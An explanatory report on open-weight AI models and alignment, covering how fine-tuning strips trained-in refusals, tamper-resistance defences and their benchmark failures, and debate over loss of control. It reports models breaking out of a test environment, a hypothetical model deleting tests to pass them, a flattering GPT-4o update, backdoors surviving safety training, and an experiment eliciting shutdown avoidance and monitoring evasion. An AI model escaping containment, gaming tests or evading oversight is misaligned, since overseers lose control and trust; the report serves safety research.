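# Whether AI alignment could be solved if frontier model weights were public, and the risk of a leak from a single datacentre

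## What are model weights, and what changes when they are public?

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the numbers, set by training, that determine what the model does. Whoever holds them can run the model and change it. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, while others keep them on their own or their hosts' computers and sell access over the internet. Many of today's safety protections work only while the developer controls the computers on which the model runs. Once someone else has the weights, the only protections left are those trained into the model, and the new holder can alter those too. This is why people disagree about whether AI alignment, the problem of giving models the aims and conduct that their developers intend, could be solved if the weights of frontier models (those at or near the highest capability of their time) were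 public.

### Training, fine-tuning and running a model

A language model is a long calculation. Software turns the user's text into numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The program that does this is short and fairly standard, so almost everything that distinguishes one model from another is in the weights. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*. They take up about 1.56 terabytes and would fit on a portable hard drive, based on figures in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

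The weights start out as random numbers. In training, a computer runs the model on a passage of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts each weight slightly to make the correct word more likely. It repeats this over trillions of words. For a frontier model, this first stage takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. Developers then train the model further to turn it from a text predictor into a usable assistant. In one common method, people rate the model's answers, and training adjusts the weights to make the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. The model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests comes mostly from this later stage.

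Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model, using far less data. *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, by aicentral, describes methods that adapt a general model to a special task in hours on a single high-end chip. A model as large as Kimi K3 needs many chips just to fit in memory, but fine-tuning it still costs a small fraction as much as the original training.

Running a model costs less than training it, but running the largest models is still expensive. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, lists 64 or more chips in its set-up for Kimi K3, and the makers of a popular program for running models call for at least eight of Nvidia's large GB300 chips. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla concluded that most people who have the weights cannot run them. A company or a well-funded criminal group could still rent the hardware.

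### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

A closed model's weights stay with its developer and its hosts. Users send text to a service and get text back. The leading American models of late 2026 are all closed. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists the newest from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the public cannot download any of them. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, though its training data and code may remain private.

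An open-source model, in the older sense that software developers use, also comes with the data and code used to build it, so that others can check how it was made and build it again. Such models are rare, but OLMo, from the research institute AI2, is one example. Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases and found that none supplied the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Without that information, auditors cannot see what a model learned from. Its absence matters less for misuse, because a person who wants to retrain a model needs only the weights. Licences also do little to prevent misuse. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's open-weight models although the licence forbade it.

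### What can go wrong

A model is aligned if its aims and behavior are what its developer intends. If a programmer asks a model to make a faulty program pass its tests, a misaligned model might delete the tests instead of repairing the program.

Misuse is harm that a person intends and a model helps cause. In one well-documented case, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*).

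Loss of control is harm from a model that acts against its operators' wishes and that they cannot easily stop. This has not yet happened on a large scale. A milder, related incident was reported in August 2026, when researchers said that Kimi K3 had broken out of an environment meant to contain it during a test of its hacking skills, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had done similar things.

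### Which safeguards survive a download

The operator of a closed service can intervene at many points. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and filter requests before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user. It can check who its customers are, watch accounts for patterns that no single request would reveal, and ban offenders. If the model is faulty, the operator can patch or withdraw it. Developers combine these measures because each one sometimes fails. Anthropic's two top models of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, show how much can depend on safeguards outside the model. According to TecAdmin, they are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards on hacking and biology, and only approved organisations may use it.

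Most of these controls are lost once someone downloads the weights. A filter is a separate program, so even if the developer publishes one with the weights, the person running the model can leave it off. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call disabling such tools trivial. The developer also has no accounts to ban and no central record of what people ask. The weights do retain the refusals learned in training and any ignorance that results from data filtering, the removal of material on a dangerous subject before training. Users can attack the refusals by fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues hold that enough retraining on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make the work burdensome. Thousands of open-weight text models with deliberately disabled safeguards are already in circulation.

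The size of the difference in practice depends on the developer as well as on how the model is released. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) tested a strong open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, but never worked against the safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic sells a competing product. Z.ai also seems to have put little effort into safeguards, so the result does not show the best that an open-weight developer could do. Closed services are vulnerable too. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers who hide instructions in a model's input succeed about half the time if they have ten tries. However, the operator of a closed service can learn of such a failure and fix it for every user at once.

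### Why release cannot be undone

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of its main models, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues compare this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that is downloaded more than 3 million times a month. If that model had shown a similar fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to use it, but it could not have replaced the copies already on other people's machines. A developer also does not know where all the copies are, since anyone who has one can pass it on, altered or not.

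Users of open models value the same permanence. aicentral points out that when Anthropic retired two Claude models, every application built on them had to move to another model or stop working. A firm that runs a downloaded model on its own computers can keep using it after the developer retires it.

A developer can still control when it releases the weights. Moonshot first offered Kimi K3 as a service and promised the weights by 27 July 2026, as Willison noted on his weblog at the time. Such a delay lets outsiders test the model while the developer can still add safeguards or withhold the weights.

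### Release, leak and theft

Outsiders can get a model's weights through deliberate release, a leak or theft. A developer that releases a model deliberately can prepare by choosing which model to publish, filtering the training data and inviting tests beforehand. A leak happens when someone with legitimate access, such as an employee, a contractor or a partner that hosts the model, passes the weights on. Theft happens when outsiders break in and copy them. Security specialists call both exfiltration, which means any unauthorised copying of weights out of the systems that hold them.

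When weights are leaked or stolen, the developer doesn't choose which model gets out or when. It may be the developer's most capable model, whose safety depended on filters and account checks because nobody planned to release the weights. A leaker may post the weights publicly. A thief, particularly one working for a state, has good reason to keep the theft secret, in which case the weights are outside the developer's control but not public.

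### How far open models trail closed ones

Open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, though estimates of the gap vary. Deliberate release is therefore a significant part of the problem.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. It uses the Progress Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which combines many tests into one estimate of general ability so that models from different years can be compared. For each major open-weight release, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to when the open weights became public. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, even though Moonshot had removed hacking material from its training. The best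 American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days behind when it was released on 1 December.

Other groups have used different measures. The research organisation Epoch AI compares models on its own general index, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies the same approach to hacking skills. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran its own hacking tests. Mozilla used data on the longest tasks, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate.

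| Measure | Published | Open-weight models | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, general ability | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |
| Epoch AI, general ability | May 2026 | Best models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware, length of task | September 2026 | Best open models | 4.4 months |
| UK AISI, hacking | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
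| Barry, hacking | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates vary partly because the lag changes from day to day. An open model's lag is smallest on the day of its release and grows by one day each day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 days to 93 in this way, although the model itself did not change. Raschka's figures for single releases measure the lag at its smallest, whereas Epoch AI's four months is an average over a period that ended before Kimi K3 existed.

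The choice of tests matters more, because developers can tune a model, knowingly or not, to tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Kimi K3 may be an example of this tuning. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged that it probably did better on benchmarks than in practical use. He guessed that it lagged by six months, while Raschka's method gives about three. He also thought that distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, was part of how Moonshot had come so close.

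How far open models trail closed ones also depends on the task, and the open models look weaker at hacking. In NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British institute and its American counterpart tested how far models could get in turning known flaws in a web browser's code into working attacks. Kimi K3 averaged 32.2% and the leading American models 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models gained full control in 20 of the 41 cases and Kimi K3 in none. A lag of a few months can therefore mean a large difference in capability if models improved a lot in those months. On Raschka's index, too, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 in early December, against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model.

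The six-to-seven-month lag in hacking ability is probably a better guide to danger than the two-to-three-month lag in general ability, at least until someone repeats the hacking comparison with a newer open model. Even the longest of these estimates is under a year, so anyone will likely be able to download a model as capable as today's best closed models by late 2027, whether or not anything leaks.

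All these measures count time from the date a closed model becomes available to the public. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. A thief inside a developer's systems could take one of those models.

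## Why would an alignment solution have to work with open weights?

Open-weight models trail closed ones by less than a year, so each advance soon reaches people whom its developer cannot supervise. The blogger Scott Alexander drew the consequence in August 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. Open weights are outside central control by design, Alexander wrote, so nobody can permanently align them against either misuse or loss of control. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

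1. The weights of highly capable models will reach many people and organisations, through release, leak or theft.
2. Anyone who holds the weights can change what the model aims at, or what it will agree to do.
3. At least one holder will do this, on purpose or through carelessness.
4. A single copy with the wrong aims, or in the wrong hands, could do catastrophic harm.

If all four premises are true, alignment that relies on the developer's control does not make the world safe, even if it works perfectly for the developer. Some of the premises are much better supported than others.

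### What each premise requires

Weights a few months behind the frontier are already spreading, but the argument requires the spread of weights capable enough to be dangerous, and that threshold stays fixed as the frontier moves. A government that steals a model and keeps it secret adds only one holder, so premise 1 depends mainly on publication. A model can also become dangerous after its release. Meta published the weights of its largest Llama 3 model in July 2024. By February 2025, as a commenter on the forum LessWrong pointed out, anyone could cheaply fine-tune it on about 1,000 worked examples to make it reason through problems at length, which had not been possible when it came out. Testing a model on the day of its release can't rule out such improvements.

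Premise 2 holds only if changing a model is much cheaper than training a new one and the changed model keeps its abilities. If removing a safeguard cost as much as the original training, or left the model useless, having the weights would give a malicious person little advantage. Tests so far mostly support the premise. Also, only one competent person has to remove the safeguards, since that person can post the result for everyone else. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) counted about 7,000 models without safeguards on the sharing site Hugging Face alone.

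There is good historical evidence that some people would use such a model to cause mass death. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) describes Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them trained scientists. Its leaders moved from predicting the apocalypse to trying to start it, and their chemical and biological attacks killed dozens of people. Others might do it out of curiosity. In April 2023 an anonymous developer set up an early AI agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It did no serious damage because the model was too weak. The group is much larger if it includes anyone who carelessly gives a capable model broad permissions and doesn't watch what it does. If enough people have the weights, premise 3 is the easiest of the four to accept.

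Premise 4 is the most doubtful. It holds only if the model can do the harm, the holder has whatever else the harm requires, and nobody stops it in time. Computing power is an obstacle to some harms. A rogue system that had to run thousands of copies of itself would need a datacentre, which few holders have. Giving advice on making a weapon takes very little computing, so the obstacles there would have to be materials, practical skill and the police.

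### How the risk grows with the number of holders

Suppose that each holder has the same small probability *p* of causing a catastrophe with the model, and that the holders act independently. One holder avoids catastrophe with probability 1 − *p*, and all *N* holders avoid it with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The probability that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

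If *p* is 0.1%, the total risk is about 0.5% with five holders, which a society might accept, but 63% with a thousand.

| Number of holders | Total risk if *p* is 0.1% | Total risk if *p* is 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 63% |

Nobody has measured *p*, so these figures only show how the risk scales. As long as the total risk is small, it is roughly *N* times *p*, so making each holder ten times safer offsets a tenfold increase in holders. Public release can increase the number of holders by far more than tenfold. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b surely has well over 1,000 separate holders, even if many of its monthly downloads are repeats.

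The assumption of independence is wrong in several ways, some of which make the estimated risk too high and others too low. The most important is that every copy of a model has the same abilities. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous enough for each holder to have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a 90% chance that it can't cause one at all. The average *p* is still 0.1%, but the total risk from 1,000 holders is now about 10% instead of 63%, and adding more holders can't raise it above 10%. The 63% figure therefore overstates the risk if the main uncertainty is about what the model can do. But if the model is dangerous, about ten of the 1,000 holders would cause a catastrophe, so stopping the first would not be enough.

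Holders also differ from one another. If 999 out of 1,000 are harmless and the last is certain to cause a catastrophe, the average *p* is again 0.1% and the total risk is 100%. The risk therefore depends on whether the group includes the worst people, and a public download excludes nobody. Five holders chosen by a developer or government might each be far safer than a random member of the public, or more dangerous if they are rival states with plenty of computing power. Finally, holders influence one another. One person's altered copy makes the next person's misuse easier, while a first serious incident would probably lead governments to act against the other holders.

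The formula also implicitly assumes that one copy is enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose that 0.1% of holders try to cause one and that each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding. Then *p* is 0.001%, and the risk from 1,000 holders falls from 63% to 1%. Most of the disagreement about open weights is about how likely each attempt is to succeed.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) examines the same problem for technology in general. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons might have been one. They need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, but nobody knew that until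 physicists worked it out. Bostrom argues that if a battery, some metal and a sheet of glass had been enough, no ban or secrecy would have held for long and many cities would have been destroyed.

The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half lasting over a decade. The default condition, which is roughly the present one, has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual",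 would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Open weights mainly raise the danger that Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, more than the dangers he describes from accidents or from states with an incentive to strike first. In a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual alone makes devastation extremely likely. Ease and destructiveness can substitute for each other. If a team of five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could spend that year producing a disease that killed billions from a single release, civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because only one team would have to succeed.

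Bostrom also explains why reducing the number of dangerous people helps less than one might expect. Nobody knows in advance whether it would take one attacker, hundreds or many thousands to devastate civilisation with a new technology. If the number needed is about equally likely to fall in each tenfold range, halving the number of willing attackers matters only in the few cases where it takes them from just above the threshold to just below it. Bostrom estimates that halving would cut Type-1 risk by 5% to 10%. (Halving covers about 0.3 of a tenfold range, so the estimate fits an uncertainty of three to six such ranges.) Licences, warnings and appeals to responsible use would therefore do little about this kind of danger, even if they worked on half the people they were aimed at.

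Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world stable: restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing that can intercept almost any attempt, and effective global governance. He thinks the first two hold limited promise. The policing he has in mind could mean continuous surveillance of everyone, and he says almost nothing about its drawbacks, which he regards as well known.

Bostrom treats the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis therefore can't establish that one copy of an AI model could do catastrophic harm. Nielsen connects it to AI, arguing that AI systems far beyond human ability could quickly find cheap means of mass destruction that people might otherwise have taken centuries to discover, or never have found. The risk of loss of control also makes the problem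 larger than in Bostrom's version, because his Type-1 cases require someone who wants destruction, whereas a badly supervised AI might cause it even if whoever held the model didn't want it.

### Three things "solving alignment" can mean

Whether open weights prevent an alignment solution depends on what the solution is supposed to achieve. People use "alignment solution" to mean at least three things: that a developer can align its own model, that the alignment persists when someone else retrains or edits the model, or that the world stays safe even though some copies are misaligned.

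Even if the four premises hold, a laboratory could still reach the first achievement and learn to give its models exactly the aims it intends. This would be a great advance even if every open-weight model were misaligned, because it would remove the danger that the laboratory's own model turns against it. It would not control what other people do with other copies, and it could even help some of those people. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) calls this the bad principal problem, in which better alignment makes misuse more effective if the system is aligned with someone who wants to misuse it. It also describes a "dangerous valley", in which better alignment makes a system safe enough for its developer to deploy but still too dangerous for society as a whole.

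Durable alignment is a direct answer to premise 2. If nobody could change a model's aims without ruining it, its spread would matter much less. But this protects only models whose developers build it in. One capable model without it, from a developer that is careless or doesn't believe in the danger, would make the argument hold again. So durable alignment would have to become normal among everyone who releases capable weights, which would take political as well as technical work.

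For the world to stay safe with misaligned copies in it, premise 4 has to be false, either because the models cannot do enough harm or because defenders can stop them. Nielsen holds that keeping the world safe is the goal that matters and that alignment is only a means to it. He compares researchers who concentrate on alignment to a swimmer who wants to reach the Olympics but trains only to strengthen weak arms. He also argues that alignment work has increased the danger, because it made AI products more attractive and so sped up the race to build stronger ones. His main example is training on people's ratings of answers, which helped make ChatGPT polite enough for a mass market. This claim is much more contestable than the distinction between aligning a model and keeping the world safe. Someone can accept that aligning one model doesn't make the world safe and still think that the world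 is safer with aligned models than without them.

### Is loss of control mainly the laboratories' problem?

Most work on keeping control of AI systems concerns the developer's own models. Andrew Dickson argued on LessWrong in early 2025 that the world therefore has no plan for loss of control in open ones. Control researchers usually assume that an organisation takes at least basic precautions, and study which precautions would be enough. Dickson thought it might be far more likely that some individual or company would build a powerful system on downloaded weights and run it without any precautions. Precautions taken at another company would have no effect on that system.

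Dickson raised this in August 2024 with researchers at Constellation, a centre for AI safety research. Most were less worried about open models than about models inside the laboratories. They usually argued that the laboratories would have the strongest models, so any tendency to escape control would appear there first, and the world would then have time to stop the release of open models with the same abilities.

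Dickson answered that each step in this chain could fail. A laboratory might not report what it had seen, since even the strongest voluntary commitments covered deployed models and not those in development. If it did, experts might disagree about whether the evidence was serious, because they had no agreed threshold. Other developers might keep publishing weights anyway, and one would be enough. Governments had made no commitment to stop them, and a restriction would have to be global to work. All the steps would have to happen within the lag between closed and open models, which was then about a year and is now a matter of months.

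Events in 2026 partly support this. Laboratories and testers publicly reported containment failures, including Kimi K3's, so the fear that nobody would report them looks too pessimistic. But the reports did not stop the releases. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3's successor, with hacking material filtered out, within about three months. None of these incidents was a catastrophe, and a much worse one might get a different response.

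In the comments, Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI control group Redwood Research, said that Dickson was confusing the purpose of researchers' work with their view of how likely developers are to be reckless. Shlegeris works on techniques that a developer could use to reduce the risk from its models. Only a developer that wants to reduce the risk would use them, but working on them doesn't mean he expects every developer to do so. He added that the world is better off if some developers, preferably the more powerful ones, have aligned or controlled models that can defend against misaligned ones.

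This is a fair defence of the research, but it concedes Dickson's main point. Techniques that only careful developers will use cannot make models safe when careless people hold them, so the world needs some other protection, and Shlegeris looks to stronger, well-controlled models to act as defenders. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the forecast *AI 2027*, gave Dickson a similar answer more confidently, saying that far stronger closed systems would find and stop a terrorist group using an open model. Dickson (2026), in *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, replied that this would require near-worldwide surveillance, which few AI leaders are willing to defend in public, and that help with biological weapons was arriving before any such defenders existed. He also complained that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written nearly 20,000 words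 on the coming dangers of AI without mentioning open models.

### What lets a developer correct a model lets others corrupt it

Making alignment durable is difficult partly because developers want to be able to change a model's behaviour, so that they can correct its faults and make it accept being shut down. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, calls this authorised steerability, as distinct from unauthorised steerability, which is an attacker's ability to make the model do what it should refuse. Safety requires high authorised steerability and security requires very low unauthorised steerability, yet both kinds rely on much the same methods, including fine-tuning. A developer that keeps the weights private can reserve the most powerful of these methods for itself, but anyone can use them once the weights are public.

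Hoscilowicz measured how easily models move in each direction. He used 76 written scenarios meant to elicit instrumentally convergent behaviour, which means steps that would help with almost any goal, such as avoiding shutdown, escaping monitoring or making copies of itself. He added a short instruction to each scenario. One version told the model to put finishing the task first and to preserve its ability to act, and the other told it to be transparent and to accept being overruled. A separate model, GPT-5.2, judged whether each answer proposed or endorsed instrumentally convergent behaviour. He tested versions of Qwen3, an open-weight family from Alibaba, with 4 billion or 30 billion weights. For each size he tried the raw text predictor ("base"), a version trained to follow instructions ("instruct") and one trained to reason at length ("thinking").

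| Model | Such behaviour when encouraged | When discouraged | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, base | 65.91% | 23.53% | 42.38 |
| 4 billion, instruct | 71.83% | 4.23% | 67.60 |
| 4 billion, thinking | 81.69% | 9.86% | 71.83 |
| 30 billion, base | 60.00% | 25.35% | 34.65 |
| 30 billion, instruct | 81.69% | 2.82% | 78.87 |
| 30 billion, thinking | 73.24% | 4.23% | 69.01 |

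A sentence or two took the larger instruct model from 81.69% to 2.82%. The base models moved least, so the training that makes a model useful also made it easier to steer in both directions. There was no sign that models become harder to steer as they become more capable, as some people fear. But both sizes are much smaller than a frontier model, and the fall from 4.23% to 2.82% between the smaller and larger instruct models is a difference of about one scenario. Hoscilowicz warns against reading anything into differences that small.

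The experiment also gives only limited support to the dilemma's claim about open weights. Hoscilowicz changed only the text that the models received, which users of closed models can do too. He showed that the same simple method works for good and bad purposes. The same is plausibly true of retraining, but he did not fine-tune any models to test this.

If a released model resisted all retraining, honest users could not repair it either, even if the developer had made a mistake about its aims. The developer would therefore have to get the alignment right before release.

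An ideal solution would let people run a model without being able to alter it. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on numbers while they remain encrypted, could do this in principle, but it is orders of magnitude too slow for large models. Researchers have also tried to remove dangerous knowledge from models, or to build models that lose their general abilities when someone retrains them for harm. Hoscilowicz considers the second approach a deterrent at best. He writes that, for now, the only widely used way to keep a model easy for its developer to steer but harder for attackers to steer is to withhold the weights.

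## Can trained-in safeguards survive retraining?

A safeguard that survived retraining would refute the second premise of the argument against open weights, that anyone who holds a model can change what it will do. Researchers have proposed dozens of such safeguards, and some make a model slower or more expensive to corrupt. None has yet withstood persistent attempts to remove it across different models, and there is now a mathematical reason to expect one class of them to fail.

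### Why a little training undoes refusals

By the end of its first stage of training, a model can already answer many of the questions that its developer will want it to refuse. Refusal training shows the model such questions paired with refusals, and adjusts the weights until it is more likely to refuse than to answer. The knowledge needed to answer stays largely intact, because nothing in the procedure acts on it. Anyone who retrains the model only has to make refusals unlikely again, without teaching it any biology or programming.

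*Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) describes experiments by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues in which retraining a model on as few as ten harmful examples made attacks on it succeed more than 90% of the time. Most of the damage to the safeguards came within the first few training steps, and the models kept their general abilities. Ten examples can't teach a model a subject, so the models must already have been able to produce the harmful answers.

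Refusals also seem to occupy only a small part of the model, according to evidence collected in *Beyond Safe Data* (2026). Safety training mainly alters the first few words of an answer, so little stops the model once it has started to comply. Refusal depends on a small fraction of the network's neurons, and a single pattern in the model's internal activity can determine whether it refuses. A theoretical explanation is that safety training uses far less data than the first stage of training. The smaller the dataset that taught a behaviour, the more easily later training disturbs it, and the model drifts back towards what it learned first.

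People can remove a model's safeguards by accident. For example, fine-tuning a model on a company's customer records often weakens its refusals. *RefusalGuard* (2026) finds the worst damage in the middle and later layers, where the adjustments for the new task interfere with the patterns that produce refusals. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) traces the failure to a narrow pathway near the model's output that turns recognition of a harmful request into a refusal. Such a pathway is easy to break and easy to restore, which would explain why refusals collapse so fast and why the collapse is reversible.

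Some trained-in behaviour does last. Researchers have given models hidden triggers, called backdoors, that survived several kinds of later safety training, as *Beyond Safe Data* notes. The backdoors probably survived because the people doing the later training did not know the trigger and so had no examples of it, whereas someone who wants to remove refusals knows exactly which behaviour to train against.

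### How researchers try to harden a model

The best-known defence is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. The developer first adds an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training, and then repeats a cycle many times:

1. Simulate an attacker who fine-tunes the model for some number of steps.
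2. Measure how unsafe the attacked model has become.
3. Adjust the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less.
4. In the same adjustment, penalise any change in how the model handles ordinary text, so that it stays useful.

In symbols, the developer looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ₁ × (average harm measure after a simulated attack on θ) + λ₂ × (loss of ordinary ability in θ)

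where λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each goal counts. The choice of harm measure turned out to be crucial. When Tamirisa and colleagues simply tried to make the attacker's training go badly, the model learned to spoil the first few steps of the attack and the later steps succeeded. They did better by training the attacked model to be as uncertain as possible about the dangerous subject. They then tried up to 26 different attacks, many unlike those used in training, and reported that the safeguards withstood hundreds of steps.

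When a model composes a harmful answer, its internal activity follows recognisable patterns. Circuit breaking trains the model so that harmful requests no longer produce those patterns, while its activity on ordinary text stays the same. If a user finds a prompt that gets past the model's refusal, the answer should come out garbled. A related method, RepNoise, pushes the activity behind harmful answers towards random noise.

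Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge itself by training a finished model to do badly on a dangerous subject while keeping its performance on everything else. The knowledge usually remains in some form. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading unlearning methods. Those examples could not have taught the model the dangerous subject, so the unlearning must have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. Even if unlearning did remove the knowledge, a user could supply some of it in the prompt. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) proposes a newer variant that tries to stop a released model from acquiring a chosen capability later.

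Other defences alter the model's weights so that later training is very slow or fails, without changing the model's behaviour. A few go further and try to make harmful training ruin the model, so that it no longer refuses the attacker's requests but is too damaged to be useful.

### What TamperBench found

For years these defences were hard to compare because each team tested its own differently. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion weights against the same nine kinds of tampering. These included deliberately harmful fine-tuning, harmless fine-tuning of the sort a business might do, and interference with a model's internal activity while it runs. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 that the inventors of various defences had hardened and published.

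For each pairing of model and attack, Hossain and colleagues searched through 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth. A model that began at 45% therefore had to stay above about 40%. Without this limit, some attacks produced models that would agree to any request but could not do any of them well. Qwen3-8B's score, for example, fell from 59% to 18%.

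The measure of harm was StrongREJECT, in which an automated judge rates a model's answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1 for whether it complies, how specific it is and how convincing it is. A refusal scores 0, and a detailed, persuasive answer scores close to 1. A model's score is its average over many requests, so a score of 0.74 doesn't mean that 74% of attempts succeed. The judge doesn't check whether the instructions would work in a laboratory.

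All 21 models had a worst-case score above 0.74. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90.

Two of the five published defences helped a little. CRL, an extension of circuit breaking, reduced the average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but after malicious tampering it averaged 0.85, the same as the undefended model. TAR lowered the worst case by 0.12, but even before any tampering the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, and the rest from answers in the wrong format. Few developers would publish a model that much worse for so little protection.

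Defences looked better against weak attacks. Hossain and colleagues tuned two of them against an attack with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. In the best case, the defence Booster cut the score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, every configuration ended at 0.82 or more. Such defences may be worth having to prevent accidents, even though they don't stop a determined attacker.

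TamperBench covers small models and tested refusals, not missing knowledge. In preliminary runs on two larger models, with 32 billion and 70 billion weights, harmful fine-tuning produced scores of 0.86 and 0.93, slightly higher than for their 8-billion-weight relatives. There is no sign so far that size protects a model, but Kimi K3 is 40 times the size of the larger of the two. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that nobody has demonstrated tamper-resistant training at the scale of a frontier model.

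### Claims of thousands of steps, and findings of hundreds

Papers that propose a defence often report that it resists thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. Casper and colleagues report that when outsiders test the same kinds of defence, the best withstand only several hundred training steps, and ordinary refusal training and unlearning fail within dozens.

Part of this gap may come from a difference in units. A training step usually processes several examples, so 500 steps at eight examples per step would use 4,000 examples. But there is also a large gap when both sides count steps. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) retrained several defended versions of Llama 3.1 8B on biology relevant to weapons. They counted the steps until each version passed 60% on a multiple-choice test of the subject, where guessing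 would score about 25%, and repeated this at different training speeds.

| Defence | Score before retraining | Steps to pass 60%, fastest case | Result at the slowest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 10 | passed after 93 steps |
| RMU (unlearning) | 26% | 23 | 56% after 510 steps |
| Circuit breaking | 25% | 23 | passed after 300 steps |
| RepNoise | 33% | 30 | 47% after 510 steps |
| TAR | 29% | 66 | 31% after 510 steps |

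TAR did best, but 66 steps is far short of the hundreds its inventors reported. Honest testing could produce such a difference. At the slowest setting (last column), TAR looked almost immune after 510 steps, so someone who tested only that setting would have had good grounds to call it robust, but an attacker will try others. Qi and colleagues had earlier overturned the original conclusions about TAR and RepNoise by changing details as minor as the random seed.

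Step counts also overstate the difficulty of removing safeguards. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Obtaining good training data on a dangerous subject might be harder, though they say it is unclear how much of an obstacle that is.

### Can a developer make retraining too slow to be worthwhile?
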